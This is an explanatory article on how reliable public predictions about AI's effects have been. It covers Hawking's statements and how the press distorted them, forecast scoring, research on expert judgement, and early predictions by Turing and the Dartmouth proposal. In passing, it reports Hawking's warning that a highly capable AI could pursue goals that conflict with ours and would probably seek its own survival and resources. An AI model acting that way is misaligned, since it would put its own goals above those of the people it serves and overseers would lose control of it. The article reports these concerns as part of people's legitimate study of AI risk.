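# Public predictions of AI's effects on society, and how reliable they have proved

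## What Stephen Hawking said about AI, and which parts can be checked

Scientists, business leaders and commentators have made public predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) since about 1950. Some give a date by which machines will match humans, and many describe what such machines would do to jobs, war or human survival. Many of these predictions can now be checked, and they have erred in both directions. Several of the field's pioneers were far too early in predicting human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do intellectual work about as well as people can. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow, while effects on jobs have often lagged behind predictions.

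In one of the best-known statements about AI, the British physicist Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) said in 2016 that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Hawking was a cosmologist, and Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, questioned how much the prestigious commentators who issued such warnings knew about AI. Hawking's remarks are still a useful first case because he repeated them for more than three years with small changes of wording, and they include nearly every kind of prediction.

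### The speech of October 2016

Hawking gave the speech on 19 October 2016 to open the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million research centre that brings together Cambridge, Oxford, Berkeley and Imperial College London. The transcript, Hawking (2016), *LCFI Launch*, is only about 400 words long but contains about ten separate claims about AI, some of which commit him to much more than others.

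Hawking started from the belief that there was "no deep difference" between what a brain can achieve and what a computer can, so computers could in theory match human intelligence and exceed it. This is a claim about what is possible, so no amount of waiting would refute it. Two years earlier, he and three co-authors had supported it by arguing that no law of physics prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than they do in a human brain.

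Hawking then named two recent advances, self-driving cars and a computer's victory at the board game Go, and mentioned the "enormous levels" of investment. He predicted that the achievements so far "will surely pale" beside those of the coming decades, which gives the prediction a rough time frame.

Hawking was more careful about AI's benefits than most summaries of him suggest. He said AI would "perhaps" help to undo some of the damage that industry has done to nature. He also said "surely we will aim to finally eradicate" disease and poverty, which commits him to almost nothing about whether we will succeed. *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, a University of Cambridge news report on the launch, opens with a stronger statement, that AI "has the power to eradicate poverty and disease". Hawking did say, with no "perhaps", that AI would transform every aspect of people's lives.

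Hawking used "will" for some of the dangers and "could" for others. He said AI will bring powerful autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, or new ways for the few to oppress the many. He also said it will greatly disrupt the economy. But he said only that AI could develop a will of its own that conflicts with ours, and that its creation could be the last event in the history of civilisation, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". Then came the famous sentence, followed by the much less famous "We do not yet know which." He explained that this ignorance was why he and a few others had called for more research in 2014. He was opening a research centre, and the speech makes most sense as a case for funding places like it.

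### One text in several versions

Much of the speech's material had already appeared in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article Hawking published in The Independent in May 2014 with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, prompted by the release of a Johnny Depp film. They wrote that militaries were already considering autonomous weapons, and that in the medium term AI might bring the economy "both great wealth and great dislocation". Further off, machines might repeatedly redesign themselves, a possibility they credited to Irving Good, who described it in 1965, and people might or might not be able to control the result. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was studying these issues, and wrote that humanity would probably do more to prepare if an alien civilisation announced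 that it would arrive in a few decades.

Whole phrases of that article return in the Cambridge speech and again in two talks of 2017. One was a video address to the technology conference GMIC, which Computerworld's *Stephen Hawking* covered. The other was a talk broadcast to Web Summit in Lisbon that November, from which Ingham, in *Stephen Hawking*, quoted long passages after his death. The strength of the wording moves about:

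| Claim | Article, 2014 | Cambridge speech, 2016 | Talks of 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past achievements and future ones | "will probably pale" | "will surely pale" | "will surely pale" |
| The economy | AI "may transform our economy" | "will bring great disruption" | "could bring great disruption" |
| Importance of creating AI | "would be the biggest event" | "could be the biggest event" | "could be the biggest event" |
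| Best or worst | "potentially the best or worst thing" | "will be either the best, or the worst thing" | "will be either the best or the worst thing" |

Between 2014 and 2016, Hawking stated two of the claims in the table more firmly and one less firmly, while the claim about the economy was strengthened to "will" and weakened again within thirteen months. These differences probably don't all reflect changes of mind. It is more likely that Hawking was reusing prepared passages and adjusting the wording for sound. One passage seems to come from somebody who disagreed with him. When the BBC reported Hawking's views in 2014, it quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, for the hopeful side. Carpenter said that nobody could know whether a superior machine would leave us "infinitely helped", sidelined or "conceivably destroyed". In both of his 2017 talks, Hawking presented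 the same three possibilities as his own, in nearly the same words. His record should therefore be assessed with the understanding that these statements are closer to several drafts of one text than to a series of separate forecasts.

That BBC report, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, is also the source of his most quoted sentence, from December 2014: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." Motor neurone disease had left Hawking dependent on a computer to speak, and the interviewer asked about AI because Hawking was showing a new communication system that used a basic form of it. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a newspaper-style reply by an AI expert, gives the question more exactly as how far engineers had come towards creating artificial intelligence. Hawking gave a conditional answer,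 that "once humans develop artificial intelligence", the machines would start improving their own design, faster and faster, and people, who evolve slowly, could not keep up.

In January 2015 (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*), Hawking and a large group of AI researchers signed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories, who included the founders of the AI company DeepMind and the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, called the end of disease and poverty "not unfathomable" and recommended research on making AI systems do what people want. The letter contains no forecast of doom.

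In May of that year, Hawking told Google's Zeitgeist conference that computers "are likely to overtake humans" in intelligence within the next 100 years, according to the version of the talk that Tech Monitor printed. He cited Moore's law, the observation that computers double their speed and memory about every two years. He said genetic engineering might also raise human intelligence, but more slowly. *Hawking AI speech* (Tegmark, 2015) likens the talk to a brief history of intelligence.

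Two months later Hawking signed a second letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). Its signatories judged that autonomous weapons were feasible in practice, if not in law, "within years, not decades". They wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

Hawking explained his fears most fully in October 2015, when he answered questions from Reddit users. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduced the answers. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," Hawking wrote. He argued that a very capable machine would achieve its goals, and that people would be in trouble if those goals differed from theirs. He compared the machine to the builder of a hydroelectric dam, who floods the ants in the valley without bearing them a grudge. He also warned readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know for sure that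 human-level AI would, or would not, arrive in their lifetime. This warning is compatible with the hundred-year forecast, because a person can think something likely within a century without knowing whether it will take twenty years or ninety.

Hawking made his most specific comments about jobs in a December 2016 column for The Guardian, quoted in the World Economic Forum's *This will be the impact of automation and AI on jobs* (2016). He wrote that automation had already "decimated" traditional manufacturing jobs and that AI was "likely to extend this job destruction deep into the middle classes", sparing only the most caring, creative or supervisory roles. He expected inequality to widen as a result. In his earlier Reddit answers, he had said that inequality would depend on politics. If machines produced everything, everyone could have a life of leisure if the machines' owners shared the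 wealth, but most people could end up miserably poor if the owners successfully lobbied against sharing it.

### What the headlines dropped

Hawking complained on Reddit that media "often misrepresent what is actually said". Comparing the small words in his statements with those in the press coverage gives his complaint some support.

Of Hawking's statements on AI, his Zeitgeist talk was the most distorted in press reports. Silicon UK's *Robots To Seize Control In 100 Years, Says Stephen Hawking* quoted him as saying that computers "will overtake humans", omitting his qualifier "are likely to". Its headline also changed overtaking humans in intelligence to seizing control. Ubergizmo (2015) went further, reporting that Hawking had predicted that sentient robots would try to destroy the human race within a century, as in the *Terminator* films. In the talk, Hawking had followed his prediction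 immediately with a call to make sure that the computers' goals are aligned with ours.

Some reports dropped words that qualified Hawking's predictions. The World Economic Forum opened its piece on the jobs column by saying that AI "is going to decimate" middle-class jobs, where Hawking had written "likely". It also quoted his 2014 sentence about the end of the human race without the word "full", and so widened the claim from machines that match or surpass people to AI of any kind. The BBC's written report of the 2014 interview left out the opening condition, "Once humans develop artificial intelligence", which The Conversation printed.

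Hawking's praise for existing AI also received little prominence. He told the BBC in 2014 that the primitive forms developed so far had proved very useful, but the BBC paraphrased this remark and placed it well below the headline. The page for its video of the interview, *Stephen Hawking*, mentions that he saw "many benefits to new technology". Few readers would have known that his warning came from a satisfied user of AI until he repeated the point in his own words in 2017.

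The BBC's main report on the Cambridge speech, *Stephen Hawking*, had a fair headline, which asked whether AI would kill or save humankind, but the video clip below it was captioned "AI could be the worst thing for humanity". A shorter BBC item, *Stephen Hawking warns of dangerous AI*, included both halves of Hawking's sentence in the text but only one in the title. IBTimes UK's *Stephen Hawking is really worried about artificial intelligence* described the possible conflict of wills as "Terminator style" and, in a round-up of his older remarks, credited the four-author article of 2014 to Hawking alone.

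Press reports of what he said in Lisbon a year later varied even more. The National's *AI could be 'worst event in the history of our civilisation'* left out the condition that opens the sentence it quotes, "Unless we learn how to prepare for, and avoid, the potential risks". Retail Customer Experience's *Stephen Hawking claims AI will destroy humans* (2017) turned "conceivably destroyed" into a certainty. The Irish Times' *AI might be best and worst thing to happen to humanity* reported both outcomes and quoted him calling himself an optimist, and Detrick (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill*, also kept the uncertainty.

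A handful of reports cannot show how common the distortion was across the press. Hawking did say, in an easily quoted sentence, that AI could end the human race, so journalists did not invent the gloom. But anyone who judged his predictions from headlines would be judging claims he never made, and "AI will destroy us" needs different evidence from "AI could destroy us unless we prepare."

### How to tell whether a prediction came true

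A *timeline prediction* gives a date by which AI will reach some level or have some effect. Hawking's hundred-year prediction, which comes due in 2115, is an example. A *conditional prediction* is about what will happen if something else happens first, as when he said that AI, once developed, would redesign itself. If the condition is never met, events won't show whether the speaker was right. A *warning* is a statement that something bad could happen, usually without a date or probability, meant to make people act. Warnings are hard to grade even in hindsight, because if people heed one and the disaster doesn't happen, the outcome looks the same as if the warning had been groundless.

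For any kind of prediction, somebody has to decide whether it came true. That decision is called the *resolution*, and it works best under a rule fixed in advance. "A computer will beat a leading professional at Go, without a handicap, before the end of 2016" can be resolved with little argument. "Will surely pale" has no such rule, so a judge has to supply one afterwards, already knowing what happened.

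Even a clear miss proves little on its own, because a careful forecaster who calls events 70% likely should expect about three in ten not to happen. A forecaster's reliability depends on *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen.

The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the *Brier score*. For each question, take the gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap, then average over all N questions:

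Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. Suppose Hawking's "probably" means 70% and his "surely" means 95%, and that one of two claims comes true. A forecaster who said "probably" both times scores (0.3² + 0.7²) / 2 = 0.29, and one who said "surely" both times scores (0.05² + 0.95²) / 2, or about 0.45. Both would have scored better by answering 50% each time, which always earns 0.25. If both claims had come true, "surely" would have scored 0.0025 and "probably" 0.09. Confident forecasts score better when they are right, but squaring the errors penalizes them heavily when they are wrong.

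Those percentages are invented, because Hawking attached no probability to any of the claims described here. The word "could" is consistent with both a 1% chance and a 60% chance, so nobody can compute a Brier score for him or say whether he was well calibrated. He has a track record only in the loose sense that we can assess a few of his claims individually, counting near misses.

### Sorting the claims

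Three claims in the Cambridge speech can be checked now. The first is that achievements up to 2016 would pale beside later ones. The second is that there would be "great" economic disruption. The speech gives no measure or date for this, but the column of December 2016 names the kinds of work that would survive, which data on employment and wages can help test. The third concerns autonomous weapons. The speech is vague about them, but the letter of July 2015 describes them as feasible within "years, not decades", a rough time limit that a judge might reasonably set at ten years. The letter's stronger forecast, that cheap autonomous weapons would spread everywhere like the Kalashnikov rifle, depends on some major military power pushing ahead with them.

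Hawking's claim about a machine whose will conflicts with ours is a conditional prediction. It assumes a system capable enough to have something like a will, and even then he said only "could". His Reddit answers were more specific. He set aside evil intent and described a capable system pursuing a goal its makers did not want. Following the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, he added that an extremely intelligent AI would "probably" come to seek survival and resources as steps towards whatever goal it had. Researchers can look for such behaviour without first deciding whether a machine can want anything. Hawking's forecast that AI would redesign itself at an increasing rate is conditional in the same way.

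Hawking's best-known prediction, that AI would be the "best or worst" thing ever to happen to humanity, has no date and gives no probability for either outcome. In the version he gave on Reddit, it applies only when human-level AI "eventually does occur", so it could stay unresolved for a very long time. His warning that creating AI "could also be the last" event in human history, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", would be consistent with human survival, whether people had learned to avoid the risks or had merely been lucky. The promise that AI would transform every aspect of life is firmer, but it also lacks a date, and a strict judge could easily refuse to call it fulfilled because it says "every".

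### The claim about progress

Hawking was right that AI's achievements as of 2016 would pale beside later ones. A fair test of the claim, though one chosen in hindsight, is whether AI has since done things that an informed listener in his Cambridge audience would have ranked far above winning at Go.

AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016. The result was startling, but AlphaGo could only play Go, a board game with fixed rules, and could not hold a conversation about it. Self-driving cars in 2016 were mostly test vehicles with a person ready to take the wheel.

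By late 2026 a single general-purpose model could hold a conversation, translate between languages, explain a legal document and write working computer programs. Results in mathematics show how far AI has moved beyond Go. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school pupils, after people had translated the problems into a formal language for them. In 2025 a version of the company's general-purpose model Gemini worked from the problems in ordinary English, solved five of the six within the contest's time limit and reached gold-medal standard. Self-driving cars have advanced more predictably, from supervised tests to driverless taxis that carry paying passengers in several cities.

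Hawking deserves some credit, but his prediction was fairly safe because AI was already advancing and attracting heavy investment. He gave the prediction "decades" to come true, and it took only one. (Tech Monitor's text of the 2015 talk has "the coming decade", perhaps a transcription error. By that version's deadline of May 2025, chatbots that could write essays and working programs had far surpassed the digital assistants on his list.) He did not specify what abilities AI would gain or how fast it would improve, so the prediction would have come true even if progress had been much slower.

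Margaret Boden, who had worked on AI for more than 50 years and also spoke at the launch that evening, told the BBC that she was rather less convinced than Hawking that the world was heading into the AI future at breakneck speed. Hawking's impression has held up better than hers on this point. Under the percentages assumed earlier, his move from "probably" in 2014 to "surely" in 2016 also improves his score on the question from 0.09 to 0.0025, but one question is far too few to show whether his "surely" deserved more trust than his "probably".

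## Why experts might be expected to predict AI badly

Research on expert judgement gives reasons to doubt that the people who build AI would predict its effects much better than Hawking, who was a physicist. The argument has two premises. The first is that experts' accuracy depends heavily on the kind of task they face, as well as on their skill and training. The second is that naming the year in which human-level AI will arrive is the wrong kind of task. If both are true, AI experts' dates should be unreliable, though the argument gives no reason to expect them to be too early rather than too late.

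### Which tasks suit experts

By the early 1990s, researchers had reached opposite conclusions about how well experts perform. Those who studied decision-making had mostly examined fields such as clinical psychology, while those who studied thinking had mostly examined static fields such as physics. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that they disagreed because they had looked at different kinds of work. He found that astronomers, chess masters, test pilots and livestock judges performed well, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors were skilled at some parts of their jobs and not at others.

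In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists from rival schools, agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment contains reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting faulty intuitions, while Klein had studied the impressive ones of fire commanders. Experienced nurses in intensive care units for newborns can spot a dangerous infection before the blood test does, because sick babies show early signs and the nurses soon learn whether they were right. Stock traders lack such reliable cues, because if public information revealed which shares would rise, their prices would already reflect it.

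We can't judge from an expert's confidence whether these conditions hold, because a lucky guess and a skilled judgement can feel the same. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he checked them by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, which infected the patients.

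### Applying the test to human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) summarised this research in a table of ten task features and used it to judge timeline predictions for human-level AI. The table below lists eight of the features. The paper explicitly applied only some of them to AI, so several entries in the last column are inferences.

| Feature | Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly | Dating human-level AI |
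|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Available | Unavailable | Almost none until such a machine exists |
| Repetition | Repetitive task | Unique task | A first arrival happens once |
| Subject matter | Static | Changing | Methods change within a few years |
| Predictability | Higher | Lower | May depend on ideas nobody has had yet |
| Experts' view of the evidence | They agree | They disagree | They disagree, even about what would count |
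| Analysis | Objective | Subjective only | Mostly personal judgement, with some measurable trends |
| Splitting the problem into parts | Possible | Impossible | Partly possible, but many predictors don't try |
| Errors | Some expected | Few expected | Expected, which is the one clear advantage |

The main reason to expect experts to predict AI badly is that they get little feedback. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow learns the result within a day, and after a year has hundreds of results to learn from. An AI researcher who predicted in 2012 that human-level AI would arrive in 2040 has to wait 28 years for a single result, and even then people may argue about whether the machine qualifies. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable, so waiting longer might not help.

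Skill at one task is also weak evidence of skill at a neighbouring one. Weather forecasters predict rain and temperature better than hail. Similarly, an AI researcher might be excellent at guessing which experiment will work this month but have no skill at predicting dates decades away. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. It can produce overconfidence, because professionals get plenty of encouraging feedback on their short-term judgements and hardly any on their long-term ones.

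Experts have disagreed widely about AI. *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), published by the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts a 2009 conversation between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI within 10 to 100 years, while Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable. Armstrong and Sotala argue that when equally qualified people reach opposite conclusions, those conclusions can't come from their expertise. That is a little too strong, since Yudkowsky or Aaronson may have understood something the other missed, but a listener in 2009 had no good way to tell which of them had.

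Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuitive judgements, so Armstrong and Sotala's case is strongest against an expert who simply names a year. A forecaster can instead break the question into parts, build a model and test it on events that come sooner, as Armstrong and Sotala recommend.

### Tetlock's study of political experts

The best-known test of expert forecasting has nothing to do with AI. Between 1984 and 2003 the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 officials, professors, journalists and others about politics and economics. They made about 28,000, according to his own summary in the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*. (The figure of 82,361 in the Journal of Accountancy probably counts several probabilities for each prediction.)

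Collins describes Tetlock's method in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed. Tetlock then measured calibration and discrimination, meaning how well a forecaster gave high probabilities to things that happened and low ones to things that didn't. He compared the experts with several other forecasting methods. The crudest, nicknamed the chimp, gave each outcome a one-in-three chance, and another projected recent trends forward.

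The experts' forecasts were barely more accurate than random guessing and usually less accurate than assuming that current trends would continue. Working in their own speciality gave them little or no advantage. Forecasters with the biggest media profiles tended to do worse than their lesser-known colleagues. "Foxes", who combined many small ideas and changed their minds readily, did better than "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything.

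Tetlock rejects the conclusion many people remember from his study, that experts are no better than dart-throwing chimps. His experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts were very poor. The economist Bryan Caplan also objected that the format made random guessing look better than it is, because the questions were hard and the answer options left out anything absurd. Experts would have done much better than chance if Tetlock had asked whether the economy would grow by a million per cent. Caplan's objection is a fair defence of experts against the comparison with chimps, but it doesn't explain why they predicted less accurately than simple trends.

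The study mostly covered periods of one to five years, which are short by the standards of AI predictions. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues later scored some forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that reached 25 years ahead. Specialists predicted which countries would become declared nuclear powers better than other forecasters did, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). They had no advantage in predicting changes to national borders, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. The samples were tiny, with four proliferation specialists among the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 among the 34 in 1997. Still, the nuclear result counts against Kahneman and Klein's view that long-term political forecasting is impossible.

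Specialists could probably forecast the development of nuclear weapons well because they knew which countries had weapons programmes and what building a bomb involves. Forecasters of human-level AI can likewise see who is investing and how much computing power those investors have. But the forecasters have never seen a finished example and don't know how many steps remain.

### Grind and insight

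Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish two kinds of progress that might lead to AI. *Grind* comes from hard work and money, and people predict it fairly well. Video games, for example, take a lot of creative work and usually come out late, but rarely absurdly late. *Insight* requires a new idea, and nobody knows how to schedule one. Many early predictions assumed that human-level AI would follow once computers matched some measure of the brain's power. The people who made these predictions treated AI as pure grind, often without showing that no new ideas were needed.

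Their example of an insight that is hard to predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Even great mathematicians can be bad at predicting such proofs. In the early 1920s David Hilbert reportedly told an audience that probably all of them would live to see the Riemann hypothesis proved, that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that none would see a proof of a third claim, about a number built from the square root of 2. The third claim was proved within a few years, as MIRI recounts, and Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, but the Riemann hypothesis remains unproved.

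Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had solved what Williams (2026) calls "math's most famous problem" with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

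Hardly anyone expected the proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it came, which makes it a good example of something hard to forecast. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis, though it had improved a related result while trying. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that one week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, about nine years later.

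The way the proof was found fits less neatly with the distinction between insight and grind. According to Alpöge, whose account is summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. If a machine can supply part of the insight, then money and computing power can produce attempts at insight, which looks a lot like grind. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had said a month earlier that mathematics was moving into an "industrial era".

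The distinction probably holds for any single problem but is weaker for a whole field. A forecaster might predict roughly how many hard problems AI will solve next year without knowing which ones. This is most plausible where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics, but no such check exists for whether a machine matches people in general. The proof also shows that a missing idea need not mean a long wait. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala took the hypothesis's age as a hint that nobody was about to solve it. They were right then, but the same reasoning would have misled them by 2026, because mathematicians had AI to help them.

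### Experts outside their own field

Armstrong and Sotala say that chief executives, historians, physicists and mathematicians will generally be no more accurate about AI than anyone else, however brilliant they are at their own work. They cite Kahneman's general research for this and don't compare these people's AI predictions with other people's. In 2019 the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne named the wider problem "epistemic trespassing", in which someone competent in one field passes judgement in another without being competent there.

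Hawking was speaking outside his expertise when he talked about jobs. So is an AI researcher who does the same, since someone can know how to train a model without knowing how employers or governments will respond to it. The chief executive of an AI company may have seen unreleased systems but still know little about labour markets. Klein observed that engineers and weather forecasters usually refuse to give opinions outside their competence, partly because their mistakes have direct consequences. People who predict the future of society seldom face such consequences.

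Making predictions outside one's own field does less harm, though, if the field's own experts have no special skill at forecasting. Tetlock's specialists struggled to beat forecasters from other fields. If predicting when human-level AI will arrive is as hard as the table suggests, a physicist may do no worse at it than a computer scientist.

Experts criticised for speaking outside their field can also reply that the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Armstrong and Sotala agree, and suggest judging non-experts' predictions with the name hidden, or asking whether they would seem as convincing from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. Hawking's claim that no law of physics rules out a machine cleverer than a person passes this test, because he and his co-authors gave a reason that others can examine. If a prediction is only a date, with no reasons given, there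 is nothing to assess once the name is hidden. Readers who lack the knowledge to judge a technical argument have to rely on the author's track record, if there is one.

### What public predictors stand to gain

Predictors may also have aims other than accuracy. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) reports Tetlock's suggestion that experts, the media and the public reinforce one another: audiences like confident experts, journalists supply them, and the experts appear because they benefit. This would help explain why more famous experts tended to make worse forecasts. It would also create a selection effect, meaning that the predictions we see are not a fair sample of those people made. MIRI suspected a similar effect in collections of AI predictions, since people who thought AI was close were more likely to say so in public.

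Money may have the same effect. A researcher who says a breakthrough is near can make a grant look urgent, and a company leader who says so can attract investors, customers and staff. Even a warning can advertise a product's power. Sceptics also have books and lectures to sell. Some predictors want to change what happens, as Hawking did when he called for research on AI's risks. Harford (2026) argues in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that predictions in general are often attempts to shape the future. If predicting a date confidently brings in money that speeds up the work, the prediction could even help to make itself come true, as in the physician's typhoid cases.

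Experts also face few consequences for being wrong. Predicting a breakthrough in twenty years makes today's work sound important, and the predictor may have retired by then. When Tetlock showed the experts he studied their failures, many said that they had nearly been right, or that they had made the right mistake because it was better to be safe than sorry. Some remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they had been.

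The evidence that incentives distort forecasts is weaker than the argument that they do. Tetlock and colleagues expected specialists in nuclear proliferation to exaggerate its risk, because the risk made their work important, but the specialists overestimated it less than the other forecasters did. However, they answered anonymously, so they had no audience to impress. A forecaster's motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a prediction more carefully, but it does not show that the prediction is false.

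### Reasons to expect better

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed AI researchers and discussed why their answers might be trusted. They accepted that single breakthroughs are unpredictable, but pointed out that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular. They saw similar regularity in AI's results in games and computer vision, and experts who know these trends could use them to make predictions.

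Computer chess shows both the strength and the weakness of this reply. In 1989 David Levy asked 43 participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. One participant correctly said 1997, 13 guessed too early, 28 guessed too late and one said never. As in Tetlock's study, extending the trend was more accurate than expert judgement. Those who simply extended the steady trend in chess programs' strength, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1990, got the date almost exactly right.

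Forecasters can use a trend to predict only what it measures. In 1976 Irving Good wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of a machine far cleverer than people. Programs later reached that strength, but they could only play chess. To predict from a trend when human-level AI will arrive, a forecaster needs a measure that rises predictably and a good reason to think that a certain score on it means human-level ability. In 2013 MIRI knew of no such measure.

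Averaging is the second reason for hope. In Tetlock's study the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their wilder errors cancelled out. Errors that everyone shares don't cancel. Suppose each of n forecasters is wrong by a shared amount b, plus a personal error that averages zero, has variance σ² and is independent of the others. The expected squared error of their average is then:

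b² + σ²/n

If forecasters share an error of 10 years and their individual errors are typically 20, one forecaster will miss by about 22 years and the average of a hundred by about 10. Adding more forecasters would hardly help. The chess experts seem to have had this problem, since even the median of their 43 guesses fell somewhere between 1998 and 2009.

The most direct answer to the case against experts is that some AI forecasts can be checked quickly. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay or driving a truck. The researchers expected 20 of them within ten years, so these forecasts can be checked while the people who made them are still working. Benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which developers score AI systems, shorten the wait further. Someone who predicts next year's score learns the answer next year and can try again, which moves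 the task towards the conditions that Armstrong and Sotala's table links to good expert performance. Tetlock's later work also counts against the case that experts predict badly, because a tournament from 2011 to 2015 found people who forecast consistently well. However, the tournament's questions generally looked less than a year ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

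Benchmarks don't help experts predict AI's effects on society. A test score can show that a model writes good legal documents, but not whether law firms will employ fewer people. To predict that, forecasters need economic data, which arrive slowly and reflect many causes besides AI.

### What each side would expect the record to show

If the pessimists are right, experts' dates for human-level AI should be widely scattered and no better than those of laypeople. Armstrong and Sotala looked for both signs in 95 dated predictions. Famous and confident predictors should do no better than others, and perhaps worse. Errors should also vary by period, with predictions too early in one and too late in another.

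The optimists would expect experts to do much better on near-term questions about measurable abilities than on distant dates. They would also expect the average of many forecasts to beat most individual forecasts, simple trend extrapolations to be hard to beat, and forecasters to improve as they see their results. Both sides would expect predictions about society to be worse than predictions about test scores.

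The failed predictions of the 1950s and 1960s don't show which explanation is right, because the pioneers had few trends to extend and little feedback. Forecasts of benchmark results a year or two ahead are a fairer test. If experts keep making the same mistake in those forecasts too, a lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation.

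## The famous predictions of 1950 to 1975, read in context

People who say that AI researchers always promise too much tend to quote the same few sentences from the field's first decades. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tracked down the originals of many of them. He concluded that excitement about human-level AI did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known examples (Muehlhauser 2016). Nearly all of these statements are predictions about what machines would be able to do, and by when, and only a few concern effects on society.

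### Turing's fifty years

In the mathematician Alan Turing's "imitation game", a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play well enough that an average judge would be right at most 70% of the time after five minutes. The machine therefore had to fool the judge in at least three games in ten. A judge who guessed at random would be wrong in about five.

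Turing's prediction is one of the easiest of the period to check, because it has a date, a time limit and a pass mark. The storage he allowed was about 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer of 1950. Ordinary desktop computers had that much memory by 2000, but nobody had a program that could pass. Chatbots could pass by about 2025, after 75 years instead of 50, and they needed far more storage than Turing had allowed.

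Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". People who spoke that way in 2000 could still expect to be contradicted, and many people still object today.

Turing called both statements conjectures and defended them as a way to suggest useful research. His friend Robin Gandy, quoted in Jack Copeland's introduction to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, said Turing meant the paper more as "propaganda" than as a deep contribution to philosophy. Like Hawking, Turing was partly trying to get people to take a subject seriously.

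### The Dartmouth proposal

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed that ten men spend two months of the next summer at Dartmouth College studying "artificial intelligence", a term the conference popularized. They assumed that people could, in theory, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to imitate it. They hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves.

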